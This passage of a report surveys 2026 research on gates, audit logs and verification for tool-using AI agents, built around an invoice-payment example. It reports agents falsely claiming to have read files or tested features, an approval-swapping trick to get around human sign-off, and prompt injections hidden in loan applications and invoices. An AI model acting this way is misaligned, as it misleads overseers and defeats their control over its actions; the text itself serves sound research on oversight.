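Yu and colleagues used a separate, hand-written set of rules to measure how many violations gates prevent, which task success doesn't show directly. On the airline tasks, 66.3% of the agent's changes broke at least one rule without gates, compared with 2.6% with gates. In retail, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, while task success stayed about the same.

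Part of the airline result comes from the agent making fewer changes. It made 116 with gates and 353 without them, although it completed more tasks with gates. The figures also depend on the interpretation of the customer confirmation policy. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the airline rate without gates is 36.8% instead of 66.3%, still far above the 2.6% with gates.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, proved mathematically that their gate software, which checks actions before they run, applies its written rules correctly. They wrote the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Across airline, retail and telecom tasks, five Qwen models made at least 33 changes that the rules forbade when they ran without gates, and none with them. The models' success rate was 70.9% with gates and 72.7% without, a difference that could be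 due to chance.

Unlike Reddy and colleagues' gates, this software blocks a call if the information it needs is missing or malformed. But the proof covers only the rules as the researchers wrote them. If they had miscopied the 50,000-euro approval limit as 500,000 euros, the proof would still have held, but the software would have applied the wrong limit.

Explaining each refusal also helps. When the software reported only that a call had not run, the agent later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 5.5% of cases. This rose to 9.1% when the software named the broken rule and gave a hint. Most blocked actions were still never completed, partly because many were never allowed.

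### Writing the rules

A company can write its gates in an ordinary programming language or in one made for the purpose. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In their example, the agent is about to send money to someone called Bob. If the recipient is not a verified family member, the software asks the user to confirm the transfer. A rule for the invoice could look like this:

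```
rule @price_differs
trigger Payment
check !matches_agreed_price
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule refers a payment to a person when the amount differs from the agreed price. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action or make the model review its plan. The review is the weakest of these because it leaves the decision with the model.

A rule this short is easy for a purchasing manager to read, but the difficult part is in the function `matches_agreed_price`, which has to find the right contract and any valid amendment, and determine whether the price includes tax.

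Wang, Poskitt and Sun also had OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write rules for household robots. About 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed about 29% of the hazardous actions. A company that relied on rules like these would rarely stop legitimate work but would let many hazardous actions through.

Yu and colleagues found that rules written by a model can also make a task impossible. A retail policy required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed to identify the customer, until the agent had identified the customer. For the invoice, a rule that the agent must read the contract before using any tool would stop it from opening the contract.

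Their software looks for such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and the information each tool accepts. It repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules for these faults. The check can't detect a rule that works but doesn't make sense. In a telecom test, the policy required agents to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule blocked requests when a bill was overdue.

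The researchers caught that mistake by replaying old runs. In runs where the agent had completed the task, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. Before switching on a gate, a company could run the same test on last year's invoices and have someone examine each payment the gate would have blocked. Some of those payments may have been wrong, so a block doesn't by itself show that the gate is faulty.

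### Checking where each argument came from

A call can satisfy every rule about amounts and still contain a value that nobody supplied. If a customer asks an agent to book a flight from Melbourne to Sydney but gives no date, the agent might fill in a plausible one, and the booking software would accept it.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, trained a small add-on to a language model to detect such invented arguments. The add-on reads the model's internal activity while the model writes a tool call. It then labels the completed call as sound, as using the wrong tool, or as containing an unsupported argument, and in the last case it identifies the argument. An argument counts as unsupported if nothing in the conversation provides it, even if the model guessed correctly.

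On a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the detector reached an AUC (the ranking score used for the Trajel classifiers) of 0.966, but it caught only 38.7% of calls with invented arguments when the cut-off was strict enough to wrongly flag 1% of other calls. Its performance also depended on the model. With unfamiliar tools, the AUC fell to 0.925 for the Qwen model, while a version for a Llama-based model reached only 0.649.

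Naming the invented argument raised the share of cases in which the agent corrected itself to 37.0%, from 23.9% with a general message that the software had blocked the call. The share of sound calls that the detector blocked also fell, from 9.4% to 2.9%.

The detector is a trained model and makes mistakes, but a program can handle part of the problem by tracing where each value came from. *ToolFence* (2026) labels an argument by whether it appears word for word in the user's request or came from a named tool or the model itself. It passes these labels to a model judge, which decides whether to allow the call.

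*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses fixed rules for a similar purpose. The software can allow a call, clean up a value, ask for confirmation or block the call. It treats values that direct an action, such as the recipient of a message, more strictly than the message's content. For example, a document may supply the text of an email but not choose its recipient. Word matching is a fairly crude way to test whether the user provided a value, though. In the paper's example, the fragment "ager@company.com" can pass.

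An agent may correctly copy a bank account number from an invoice that a fraudster has altered, so the source of the number matters too. Yu and colleagues tested a rule that allows payments only to recipients the user has named or paid before. In simulated banking tasks with hidden malicious instructions, the attackers reached their goal in 46.5% of runs without gates and in none with them. However, in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent an unwanted payment that the rule permitted because the user had paid the recipient before.

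The same rule blocked a legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. On banking tasks without an attack, the success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. A company could block fewer legitimate payments by having someone verify each new supplier's account and store it in a protected list. The gate would then check the account number on the invoice against that list, so the agent would not have to decide whether a new number looked trustworthy.

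### Keeping the record and the approval tied to the action

*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) saves the proposed action, the gate's decision and any human approval in a tamper-evident log before it permits the action. Ordinary software may record a decision after acting on it. If it crashes in between, a company could, for example, have made a payment with no record of why.

For the invoice, Janus would record the proposed payment of 48,000 euros. A gate would then request approval from the purchasing manager and record the answer. The payment could go ahead only after that. The gate would decide from the log's contents, so an auditor could later repeat the decision without running the agent again.

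Arslan tested an agent with and without Janus on 50 invented loan applications. The agent could approve loans of up to 5,000 euros. When the model's prompt included this limit, the model declined every application above it, and neither version paid one. When the prompt left out the limit, the model approved six loans that were too large. The version without Janus paid all six, and the version with Janus paid none.

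As Arslan points out, a three-line check of the amount would also have stopped the six loans, so the test doesn't show that Janus catches bad payments better than a simple gate. Janus does add evidence of why each payment went ahead or stopped. It took about 0.14 to 0.16 seconds more for each completed application when the software handled one at a time.

Human approval can fail if the software doesn't tie it to the exact action. While testing Janus, Arslan found that an agent could request approval for 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 while waiting, and use the approval for the larger amount. Each log entry looked valid on its own, so the audit software missed the change. Arslan tied each approval to the original proposal. Later reviews found five ways around this fix, and further changes closed them.

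*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes software that guards against a similar change after a call has been checked. The software computes a short fingerprint of the tool and its arguments when it approves the call, computes it again just before running the tool, and refuses the call if the two fingerprints differ. For an invoice approval, the fingerprint should cover the amount, supplier, bank account and order number, because a manager who agreed to the amount may not have agreed to a new account.

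Janus also can't check whether the agent described the request correctly. One loan application contained a hidden instruction that made the model record 4,000 euros instead of the 40,000 requested. When Arslan replaced the model's approval step with a program that approved everything, Janus paid the 4,000 euros because that amount was under the limit. Similarly, if the invoice agent enters the wrong order number, a gate may compare the price with the wrong contract. Having the payment software read the order number directly from the invoice record would be safer.

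How firmly Janus can stop an action depends on how a company connects it. In one arrangement, Janus sits between the agent and the payment tool and holds the request. In the other, the agent's own software checks with Janus and then makes the payment itself, so it could still pay after Janus rejects the request. The loan tests used the second arrangement.

Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes recording this difference in a certificate for each important action. The certificate would contain the request, the authority for it, the agent's assumptions, any approval and the outcome. It would also state which of four cases applied: the approval system could stop the action before it ran, another program enforced the decision, the agent's software went ahead without a firm check, or the system only received a report afterwards. This would help an auditor, because "approved by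 purchasing" means little if the payment could have gone through without purchasing's answer.

### Rules that need judgement

One objection to gates is that they cover only rules a program can check. A program can compare 48,000 euros with 46,000, but it can't easily determine whether a supplier has a good reason to raise its price.

In some kinds of work, ordinary programs can check most of the rules an agent must follow. *PROBE* (2026) sets 20 policies for a simulated flight-booking agent, and programs can check 16 of them. The other four concern whether the agent mentioned premium options, suggested a return trip, obtained clear confirmation and kept internal pricing private. The researchers wrote the policies with checking in mind, though, so a company's existing rules may be harder to turn into programs.

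A company can sometimes require a manager to approve a payment by pressing a button on a screen that shows the exact payment. This creates a record of consent, so a program doesn't have to judge whether an email amounts to consent. Sankar and colleagues designed their gates to accept this kind of confirmation, but in their tests a language model stood in for the screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

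Another option is for a program to decide based on a model's judgement. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), the model estimates how likely an action is to break each of 27 rules. The program is predictable, but the model's estimates can still be wrong. When *AgentPolicyForge* tested three models as guards, they let forbidden calls through in about 10% to 17% of the cases meant to provoke such calls.

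Enforcing a poor judgement can be worse than leaving the agent alone. Zhang, Kweon and Han tested this on tasks where the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when an action was due. A small Qwen model scored 63% with only the conversation and 55% when software enforced the judgement of a separate model call, because most of the actions the software blocked were due. For uncertain cases like these, it would be better to show the agent the relevant record or ask a person.

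A gate that checks only write actions can also miss mistakes earlier in a procedure. In the telecom tasks that Kang and colleagues used, an agent often has to diagnose a fault, give the customer an instruction and check the result, all without changing a company record. Checking only write actions raised GPT 5.4's success rate from 38.4% to only 40.6%. A second model that tracked the whole procedure and gave the agent the next step raised it to 86.6%. For the invoice, the required steps are few enough for the payment gate to check them all at the end.

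Gates on tool calls don't control what an agent writes. In customer-service and travel tests by Sankar and colleagues, attacks that needed only a harmful reply succeeded in 30.2% of runs with gates and 41.0% without them. The invoice gate could stop the payment while the agent emails the supplier that the company has accepted the new price. If sending email is a tool call, the company can require approval for it, but preventing a false statement in the agent's final report takes a gate that checks its conclusions.

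## Reporting only the conclusions that completed checks allow

A gate on conclusions compares what the agent is about to report with the results of the checks it has run. It could stop the agent from telling the purchasing manager that the invoice is ready to pay while the price is unconfirmed.

### Fixing the requirements before the checks

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a gate of this kind for agents that check records against an organisation's requirements. In its hypothetical example, a company receives reports of software vulnerabilities and wants to know which ones are ready for its analysts to investigate. The company accepts a report that has a description and either a link to a published advisory (a public notice about the flaw) or both a severity rating and a curator-reviewed advisory.

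An agent that finds no curator review can make two mistakes. It may accept the report anyway, which is an unsupported conclusion. Or it may say only that the report has a description, without checking the link that could have justified acceptance. The paper calls this a missed conclusion. PRIME deals with both in five steps:

1. Before any check runs, the company fixes the combinations of checks that would be enough for each conclusion. The paper calls these combinations evidence routes. A person or a model can write them from the list of conclusions and available checks, without seeing what the report contains. The software stores a fingerprint of the routes, so nobody can rewrite the requirements after a check fails.

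2. A program outside the model, the runtime, records in a ledger whether each condition is true, false or still unknown.

3. The runtime refuses any conclusion that lacks a complete route. It writes the answer itself from fixed templates, so the agent can't add claims of its own.

4. The runtime finds the strongest conclusion still within reach of the remaining tool calls and tells the agent which checks its cheapest route still needs. Meanwhile it holds back weaker conclusions, and if the agent tries to stop, it sends up to three reminders.

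5. If the agent stops anyway, the runtime can run the missing checks itself. It can read a named field, but it can't make a judgement that needs a model or a person.

Suppose the agent has checked the first three conditions in the example:

| Condition | Ledger | First route | Second route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report has a description | True | Needed | Needed |
| It has a severity rating | True | Needed | |
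| A curator reviewed the advisory | False | Needed | |
| It refers to a published advisory | Unknown | | Needed |
| The reference has a web address | Unknown | | Needed |

The failed review rules out the first route, but the second needs only two more checks. PRIME does not accept the report yet and directs the agent to the advisory reference.

The invoice could also have two routes to the conclusion "the company agreed to this price", through either a signed contract or a signed amendment that gives the invoiced amount. When the contract shows 46,000 euros, the runtime would have the agent look for an amendment before reporting a dispute.

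### What the gate guarantees

Let *z* be the ledger and P(*d*) the set of routes to a conclusion *d*. Write *z* ⊨ *p* when the ledger satisfies every condition in route *p*. The agent may report the conclusions in

Auth(*z*) = { *c* : *z* ⊨ *p* for some *p* in P(*d*), where *d* is *c* or a stronger conclusion }.

The agent may report a conclusion only if the ledger completes a route to it or to a stronger one. In the table above, the ledger completes only the route to "the report has a description". An auditor with the routes and the ledger can repeat this test without rerunning the agent.

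The rule compares recorded results with written requirements. It can't detect a bad requirement or a false record, so an authorised conclusion may still be untrue. Khosravi and Huo express this as a bound on the chance that a user sees an unjustified conclusion:

Pr(unjustified) ≤ Pr(wrong rules) + Pr(wrong results) + Pr(gate fails) + Pr(text overstates).

The last two terms cover cases where the gate releases a conclusion its rule forbids, and cases where the final text claims more than the gate released. Both terms are zero if the runtime and templates work as specified. Then, if the company's rules would authorise a wrong conclusion in 1% of cases and the ledger contains a wrong result in 3%, users would see an unjustified conclusion in at most 4% of cases. The true figure would probably be lower, because some wrong results don't change the conclusion.

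A gate can correctly apply an absurd rule. In the real record behind the vulnerability example, a curator had reviewed the advisory. To create a failed check, the researchers required the review field to contain "True-alt", a value that no record can have. The gate then had to reject a conclusion that the company in the example would have accepted.

Khosravi and Huo also prove that completion reaches the strongest justified conclusion if the rules are correct, every check is exact, the software looks in the right places and enough tool calls remain. This can take more calls than the shortest route to that conclusion, because PRIME tries the strongest reachable conclusion first and may use calls on a route that fails. In one of the paper's examples, two checks would justify the middle of three conclusions, but PRIME first uses three calls on the strongest one, which fails, so it needs five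 in all. With only four, it reports the weakest. A company can avoid this by allowing at least as many calls as there are different checks across all the routes.

### Showing the rules and enforcing them

SUFFICE, a benchmark built to test PRIME, has 938 tasks based on public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. The main experiment used 480 of them, with up to 20 tool calls per task. Each task has three conclusions of increasing strength, worth 33.3, 66.7 and 100 points. An agent earns the points for the strongest conclusion it reports that the source records support. Many records can't support the top conclusion and 84 tasks support none, so the highest possible average is 59.2 points.

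The agent's model was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. The researchers gave it more and more information, then added PRIME's parts one at a time:

| Version | Unsupported conclusions | Answerable tasks answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and tools only | 13.0% | 59.0% | 17.9 |
| Also told to verify and shown the checks | 22.3% | 89.9% | 26.9 |
| Also shown the routes | 22.3% | 98.5% | 32.7 |
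| Also shown its ledger | 26.7% | 99.0% | 38.0 |
| Gate added | 0% | 99.0% | 30.1 |
| Guidance added | 0% | 100% | 45.5 |
| Completion added | 0% | 100% | 59.2 |

The fully informed agent, which was shown the rules and its own results, still broke the rules. In 67 cases, it reported a conclusion even though its ledger already recorded a failed check on every route to that conclusion.

But the informed agent also answered far more often, which gave it more chances to be wrong and explains at least part of the rise from 13.0% to 26.7%. It stated a conclusion in 466 tasks, and 128 of those conclusions (27.5%) were unsupported. The published figures imply that between about 21% and 27% of the plain agent's conclusions were unsupported, so the two agents may have been almost equally unreliable per answer.

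The plain agent was also often right by luck. It reported something its recorded checks had not established in 56.9% of runs, but only 13.0% of runs ended in a conclusion that the records did not support.

The 0% result follows from the design. The gate enforced the same routes that served as the answer key, and every check read its field exactly, so both remaining terms in the error bound were zero. The result confirms that the software does what the proof requires, but it doesn't show how often a company would see errors with rules it wrote itself.

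Adding the gate alone lowered the average score from 38.0 to 30.1, because the agent tended to settle for the first conclusion the gate allowed. Adding guidance raised it above 38.0, and completion brought it to the maximum by adding fewer than one tool call per task on average.

A company might instead let the agent answer freely, reject unsupported answers and ask it to try again. Khosravi and Huo calculated that even a perfect filter with unlimited retries would score at most 43.5 on the evidence the informed agent had gathered. That is higher than the score for the gate alone and close to the score for PRIME with guidance. Reaching the maximum would require making the agent run more checks.

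Allowing intermediate conclusions also improved the score. When the researchers allowed only the strongest conclusion or none, the score fell to 8.1. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because 328 of the 480 tasks don't support the strongest conclusion. But on the other 152, this version scored 25.7, compared with 65.8 for PRIME with guidance. An agent in a payments office should therefore be able to report "the goods arrived, but the price is unconfirmed" when it can't approve the invoice.

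Better models may need less help. With gpt-oss-20b, another open model, guidance alone raised the score from 26.9 to 58.5, close to the maximum. With Mistral-Small-24B, guidance raised the score only from 29.3 to 36.6, and most of the improvement came from completion. The researchers didn't test any current frontier models, so it is uncertain how large these gains would be today.

In the paper's own comparison, a fixed script that followed the routes without any language model also scored 59.2. This is the strongest objection to using an agent for these tasks, because a company doesn't need an agent to choose the checks if every check reads a known field.

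An agent is more useful when the evidence has to be found. It can save calls by choosing where to look when calls are limited, but it is a poor judge of when to stop. In a harder version of the test, each condition had three possible fields. With only as many calls as the shortest route required, PRIME scored 51.5 and a script that tried the fields in order scored 40.3. With twice as many calls, the script's score rose to 58.5, while PRIME's fell to 48.8 because the agent stopped too early. Completion raised PRIME's score to 59.2.

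### When a model decides what a text says

Some checks require reading a passage. The researchers tested these in 240 tasks where the model had to decide, for example, whether a trial's eligibility criteria allow only adults or whether a security notice names the affected software. The runtime accepted a judgement only if the model had read the text and supplied an exact quotation from it. The researchers hid the database fields containing the correct answers and used them for marking.

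PRIME with guidance now reported unsupported conclusions in 4.6% of tasks, about the same as the informed agent without a gate (4.2%). The gate enforced the routes, but about 10% of the judgements in the ledger were wrong, and guidance made this worse by prompting more judgements. Without guidance, PRIME reported unsupported conclusions in 1.7% of tasks, but its score was also lower (47.4 compared with 57.5).

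Adding a second judgement reduced unsupported conclusions to 0.8%, or two of 240 tasks. The same model looked at the condition and the text again without seeing its first answer, and the runtime recorded a result only if the two answers agreed. The score dropped slightly, to 55.1, and each task needed 1.2 more model calls on average.

The second judgement also blocked many correct answers: 46 of the 65 it blocked matched the database. This trade-off is reasonable when a wrong conclusion does much more harm than a missed one. For the invoice, a second judgement would suit deciding whether a letter counts as a signed amendment, as long as a person handles the cases where the two judgements differ.

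### Rules taken from a regulation

In the main experiment, the researchers supplied rules that were correct by definition. They also tried rules that a model had drawn from the US regulation on reporting clinical trial results. The three conclusions were that a trial must report its results, that the results are due, and that the sponsor submitted them late.

Qwen2.5-32B wrote several candidate sets of rules. The researchers chose one by comparing its verdicts with those of a public tracker on 600 trial registrations, froze it, and tested agents on 600 others:

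| Agent | Unsupported conclusions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Informed agent without a gate | 0.0% | 31.2 |
| PRIME without completion | 0.3% | 32.3 |
| PRIME with completion | 3.2% | 47.7 |

Here the agent without a gate made the fewest errors. It mostly stopped at the weakest conclusion, which couldn't count as wrong because the sample contained only trials the tracker already followed. With Completion, the agent went on to reach stronger conclusions, which depended on a faulty deadline rule.

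The regulation extends the deadline for sponsors who file a certain kind of certification, but the model's rules left this out. When a script applied the rules to all 1,999 test registrations, 70 conclusions were unsupported, and 55 of those involved a certification. Running every check therefore increased the effect of the missing rule. Companies that replay old cases to test their rules should include cases with exceptions like this one.

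The rules must also define when a missing record counts as evidence. In a related test with rules written by Claude, the runtime reported late submission for 73 of 86 trials whose sponsors had filed late, but for none of the 80 whose sponsors had never filed, because those had no submission date to check. The tracker treats a missing submission as a failure to submit, and PRIME would need an explicit rule to do the same. For the invoice, a rule could allow the conclusion that the company has agreed to no change once someone has searched both the purchasing files and the legal archive and found none.

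### Three related systems

Earlier systems also check an agent's claims before accepting them. *ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) does this for research papers. It keeps a ledger of every claim a paper might make and lists the files each kind of claim requires. A claim that a method improves results, for example, needs records of the runs, a fixed baseline for comparison and an audit. A program checks that the files exist and can also check their contents. If any files are missing, the claim stays in the ledger as blocked, so a failed attempt remains in the project's history.

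On 16 analysis tasks, ResearchLoop reduced the share of unsupported claims by 8.43 percentage points compared with an unstructured prompt. The evidence is fairly weak, because the result could plausibly be due to chance (*p* was about 0.08) and an earlier test with 225 runs found no effect from the gate. The scoring program also counted a claim as supported if it referred to an existing file or figure in the project, even if that source didn't support the claim. Xia and Wang themselves warn that gates can turn into paperwork.

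*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to programming agents. When an agent says its code is "tested" or "done", that is only a claim, and a software gate changes the status only when current, machine-checkable evidence meets the requirement. Without such evidence, the agent must repair the work, settle for a lower status or stop. "Proof" here means evidence that the gate accepts, not a guarantee that the code is correct.

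The main experiment counted runs in which an agent's work passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. This happened in 31 of 1,800 runs with a simple loop, 14 with an added reviewer, and 2 when the agent could not proceed until it passed the review. Most of the improvement over the added reviewer seems to come from making the review binding. The experiment covered only 24 tasks and one model family.

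Such a gate needs evidence about the current version of the work. In *Loop Engineering* (2026), each evidence record includes the claim, the item and version checked, the checker, the result and the time. A task can close only when every required claim has a passing result for the current version. If the supplier sends a corrected invoice, the price check on the old one no longer counts.

The agent must not be able to write these records. During the development of *Nidus* (2026), a system for software engineering, an agent submitted evidence marked "passed" for features it had never tested. A gate that relied on those entries would have approved the untested work.

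Gates also need maintenance. *Bounded Loops* (2026) distinguishes a stale gate, which starts to reject good work because its reference data is old, from a hollow one, which still runs but no longer restricts anything. People complain when a stale gate rejects their work, but they may not notice a hollow one. For example, if the accounting software renames its price field and the gate compares two blanks, every invoice will match. A company could catch this by regularly submitting a test invoice that the gate should reject.

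The third system, by Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, investigates security alerts and works with probabilities instead of fixed routes. A controller outside the model lists the possible causes and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule after each query. To choose the next query *a*, it calculates the expected reduction in uncertainty,

H(*p*) − Σ P(*o* | *a*) H(*p* after *o*),

and divides it by the query's cost. H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, *p* is the current set of probabilities, and the sum runs over the possible results *o*. The controller can conclude once one cause reaches a probability of 0.8 and a current observation supports it.

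In one case, an alert reported many failed logins, and nine possible causes each started with a probability of 11.1%. The first two queries returned normal results, which left three likely causes at 32.7% each. The third query found an administration page open to the internet without a password, which raised the probability of that cause to 96.6%, and the controller stopped. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, had requested the login records at all three steps.

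In an earlier study, that model requested another query in all 3,389 of its decisions instead of stopping, even when the answer was nearly certain. When the controller was allowed to stop the querying, the share of cases with a verified verdict rose from 0% to 91.7%. For another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that share rose from 12.5% to 100% when the controller chose the queries.

The controller also reached 91.7% with no language model, so the model added little in many of these cases. The alerts were simulated, and the controller's probability tables came from the same simulation. When the models estimated the tables themselves, success fell to between 6.9% and 37.5%. A company would need a good set of resolved alerts before it could use this method.

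Khosravi and Huo rebuilt the three systems to work on their 480 tasks, with the same model, requirements and limit on tool calls:

| System | Unsupported conclusions | Conclusions beyond its own checks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchLoop | 0% | 0% | 47.7 |
| Proof-or-Stop | 0% | 0% | 52.0 |
| HESP | 0% | 11.7% | 59.2 |
| PRIME without completion | 0% | 0% | 45.5 |
| PRIME with completion | 0% | 0% | 59.2 |

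They also adapted AgentSpec, which prevented unsupported conclusions but scored at most 40.1, and GLEAN, which let them through in 14.4% of tasks.

Without its completion step, in which it runs the remaining checks itself, PRIME did no better than ResearchLoop and worse than Proof-or-Stop, although Proof-or-Stop used more than twice as many model calls. PRIME's lead over both systems depends on that step. The researchers didn't add it to the other systems, so the comparison doesn't show whether PRIME's routes are better than the alternatives. The rebuilt versions of these systems may also perform differently from the originals.

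HESP matched PRIME's best score by sometimes concluding before it had checked everything. Those early conclusions were all correct because the controller had learned from similar tasks how often each condition held. With a neutral starting point instead, 5.0% of its conclusions were unsupported. A security team deciding which alert to open first might accept a well-informed estimate, but an auditor who wants to see the signed amendment would not.

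### Proofs built from tool results

EG-VAR, the system in Ren's *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026), requires more than a completed list of checks. It labels a conclusion "verified" only when a computer has checked a formal proof that derives the conclusion from tool results. The system uses Lean, the language in which Sankar and colleagues wrote their action rules.

Suppose someone asks which state in a table has the highest rate of HIV infection:

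1. A model translates the question into a formal statement with a gap for the answer.
2. A tool finds the row with the highest rate, and the surrounding software records the query and result in a form that the model can't create itself.
3. A rule for that table, which Ren calls a lift, connects the stored values to the world. Here it says that the "state" column identifies the place each row describes.
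4. The model fills in the answer and proposes a proof.
5. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts or rejects it. If the model runs out of attempts, the system abstains.

EG-VAR also has three weaker labels: supported, plausible and speculative. The software can lower a claim's label but never raise it.

The first experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 120 questions about tables. The researcher's tools had already selected unambiguous questions and translated them correctly. EG-VAR answered all 120, while the same model with the same tools but no proofs answered 114.

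The next experiment changed the tables so that they contradicted what the model had learned in training. One listed Mont Blanc at 4,500 metres, lower than Monte Rosa at 4,634. On two sets of 20 comparisons, Sonnet with tools followed the table 16 times in the first set and 18 in the second, while EG-VAR followed it every time. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, also followed the tables every time with tools but no proofs. The proofs therefore helped only Sonnet, which sometimes answered from memory instead of using the tool's result.

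In practice, a model would also have to translate each question. When Ren tested this on the 120 questions, Sonnet got 84.2% right and Claude Opus 87.5%. Translation errors accounted for 3.3% of Sonnet's results and 1.7% of Opus's. The remaining failures were ambiguous questions, mistakes in the benchmark's answers, and cases in which the system abstained or gave up. Translation errors are the most worrying, because the system can produce a valid proof of a claim that nobody asked about. If the model translated "the agreed price" as "the latest price on file", the kernel would still accept a valid proof about the latest price.

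An auditor can recheck a finished proof without running the language model, but still has to trust the kernel, EG-VAR's own library of about a thousand lines, the tools, the software that records their results, the lifts, and the source data. Ren says that a wrong lift can certify a wrong claim, and that the guarantees don't cover every kind of corrupted data.

For the invoice, a sensible lift would take the agreed price from the price field in the archive of signed contracts, unless a signed amendment replaces that price. If someone attached the same lift to the old price list in the shared folder, EG-VAR could prove that the company had agreed to pay 44,000 euros. A purchasing manager would therefore have to review each lift. This is manageable because one lift serves every invoice that relies on the same kind of record, but a mistake in the lift would affect all of those invoices.

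## Whether an agent's account of its own work is true

PRIME writes its conclusions from fixed templates, but most agents write their own final reports. Suppose the agent in the invoice example tells the purchasing manager, "I searched the purchasing files and the legal archive, found no amendment and put the payment on hold." The manager can look up the contract price but can't easily tell where the agent searched.

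### Overclaims, errors and undisclosed gaps

A report like this can mislead the manager in several ways:

| What the agent writes | What happened | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| "I searched both archives and found no amendment" | It searched only the purchasing files | Overclaim |
| "The contract sets the price at 64,000 euros" | It opened the contract, which gives 46,000 euros | Factual error |
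| "I found no amendment" | It searched only the purchasing files | Undisclosed gap |
| "I found no amendment in the purchasing files. I did not search the legal archive." | It searched only the purchasing files | Accurate report of incomplete work |

A reviewer can catch the overclaim from the agent's trace alone and the factual error from the contract alone. The undisclosed gap is harder to catch because the sentence is true. It misleads only because the manager expected the agent to search both places.

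An agent can overclaim and still make the right decision. For example, an agent that falsely claims to have checked the legal archive may still have been right to hold the payment. The overclaim may also be unintentional, because the agent may have lost track of what it did.

Tests that score only the outcome miss these problems. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a benchmark of 507 business workflow tasks, 477 of which are scored only on the final state of the business software and any side effects. An agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly can still pass these tasks.

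### Claiming to have read every file

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents falsely claim to have finished a review. Three of the five tasks in their test, OverclaimBench, involve code: a security audit, a check of cloud infrastructure, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two involve text: reviewing 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's next few weeks of work from 519 documents.

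Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs. The instructions were ordinary requests that did not pressure the agent to cheat, and they asked it to explain what its review had covered. For the eight commercial models, the researchers confirmed that all the files for a task fit in the model's context window at once.

To measure which files an agent has read, the software lists the lines in each file that appear in no other file. It counts a file as touched if at least one of those lines appears in a tool result that the agent receives. A search that returns one such line is enough, but a filename alone is not. The test is lenient, so an agent that fails it has seen none of the unique lines from at least one file.

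When an agent missed a file, a model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read its final message and saved report alongside a list of the files it had and had not touched. The judge decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it unsaid or falsely claimed a complete review. The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each task and checked whether each report mentioned them:

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
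|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Missed files and left the gap unsaid | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In those runs, 80.4% of the reports were misleading: 52.8% falsely claimed that the review was complete, and 27.5% did not mention the unread files.

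Some of the false claims were extreme. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 proof files and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other claims were true but easy to misread. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but compiling a program doesn't show its text to the model, and the agent had seen text from only 136 of the files. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 said in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named the main group it had left unread.

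The models also misled readers in different ways. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 59.0% for Opus 5. But Grok failed to mention the gap in another 65.9%, which Opus never did. A company that counted only explicit false claims would conclude that Grok reports more reliably, although Grok's reports on incomplete reviews were misleading more often overall.

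Whether an agent read everything matters to someone relying on its report, because agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they had not. The comparison between overclaims and complete reviews is less clear, because the rates combine easy and hard tasks. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of those admissions came from the proof review, where defects were harder to spot, but they at least told the reader that defects might remain. The difference between 58.2% and 32.4% may also partly reflect which tasks the agents finished.

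An agent can read a file without checking it. When the researchers gave a model a defective proof to approve, in some runs it restated the faulty step in corrected form and approved the proof. In those runs, it also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. An agent processing an invoice could similarly open the contract, assume the usual payment terms and report that it had checked them. The trace would show that it read the contract, so this kind of false claim would pass OverclaimBench's test.

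These rates don't estimate how often agents overclaim in everyday work. The researchers made the tasks large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies. Five tasks are a small sample. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of incomplete reviews, but this measures only its consistency, not whether people would agree with it.

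Smyth and colleagues tested a situation much closer to reviewing 240 invoices at the end of a quarter than to checking one invoice against four records, where an agent has little work to skip.

### Sharing the reading among several agents

One possible remedy is to divide a long review among several agents. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models in 1,200 further runs. In half of the runs, the main agent had to give substantial parts of the review to subagents, separate agents that report back to it. In the other half, it had to do the whole review itself.

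| | Working alone | Using subagents |
|---|---|---|
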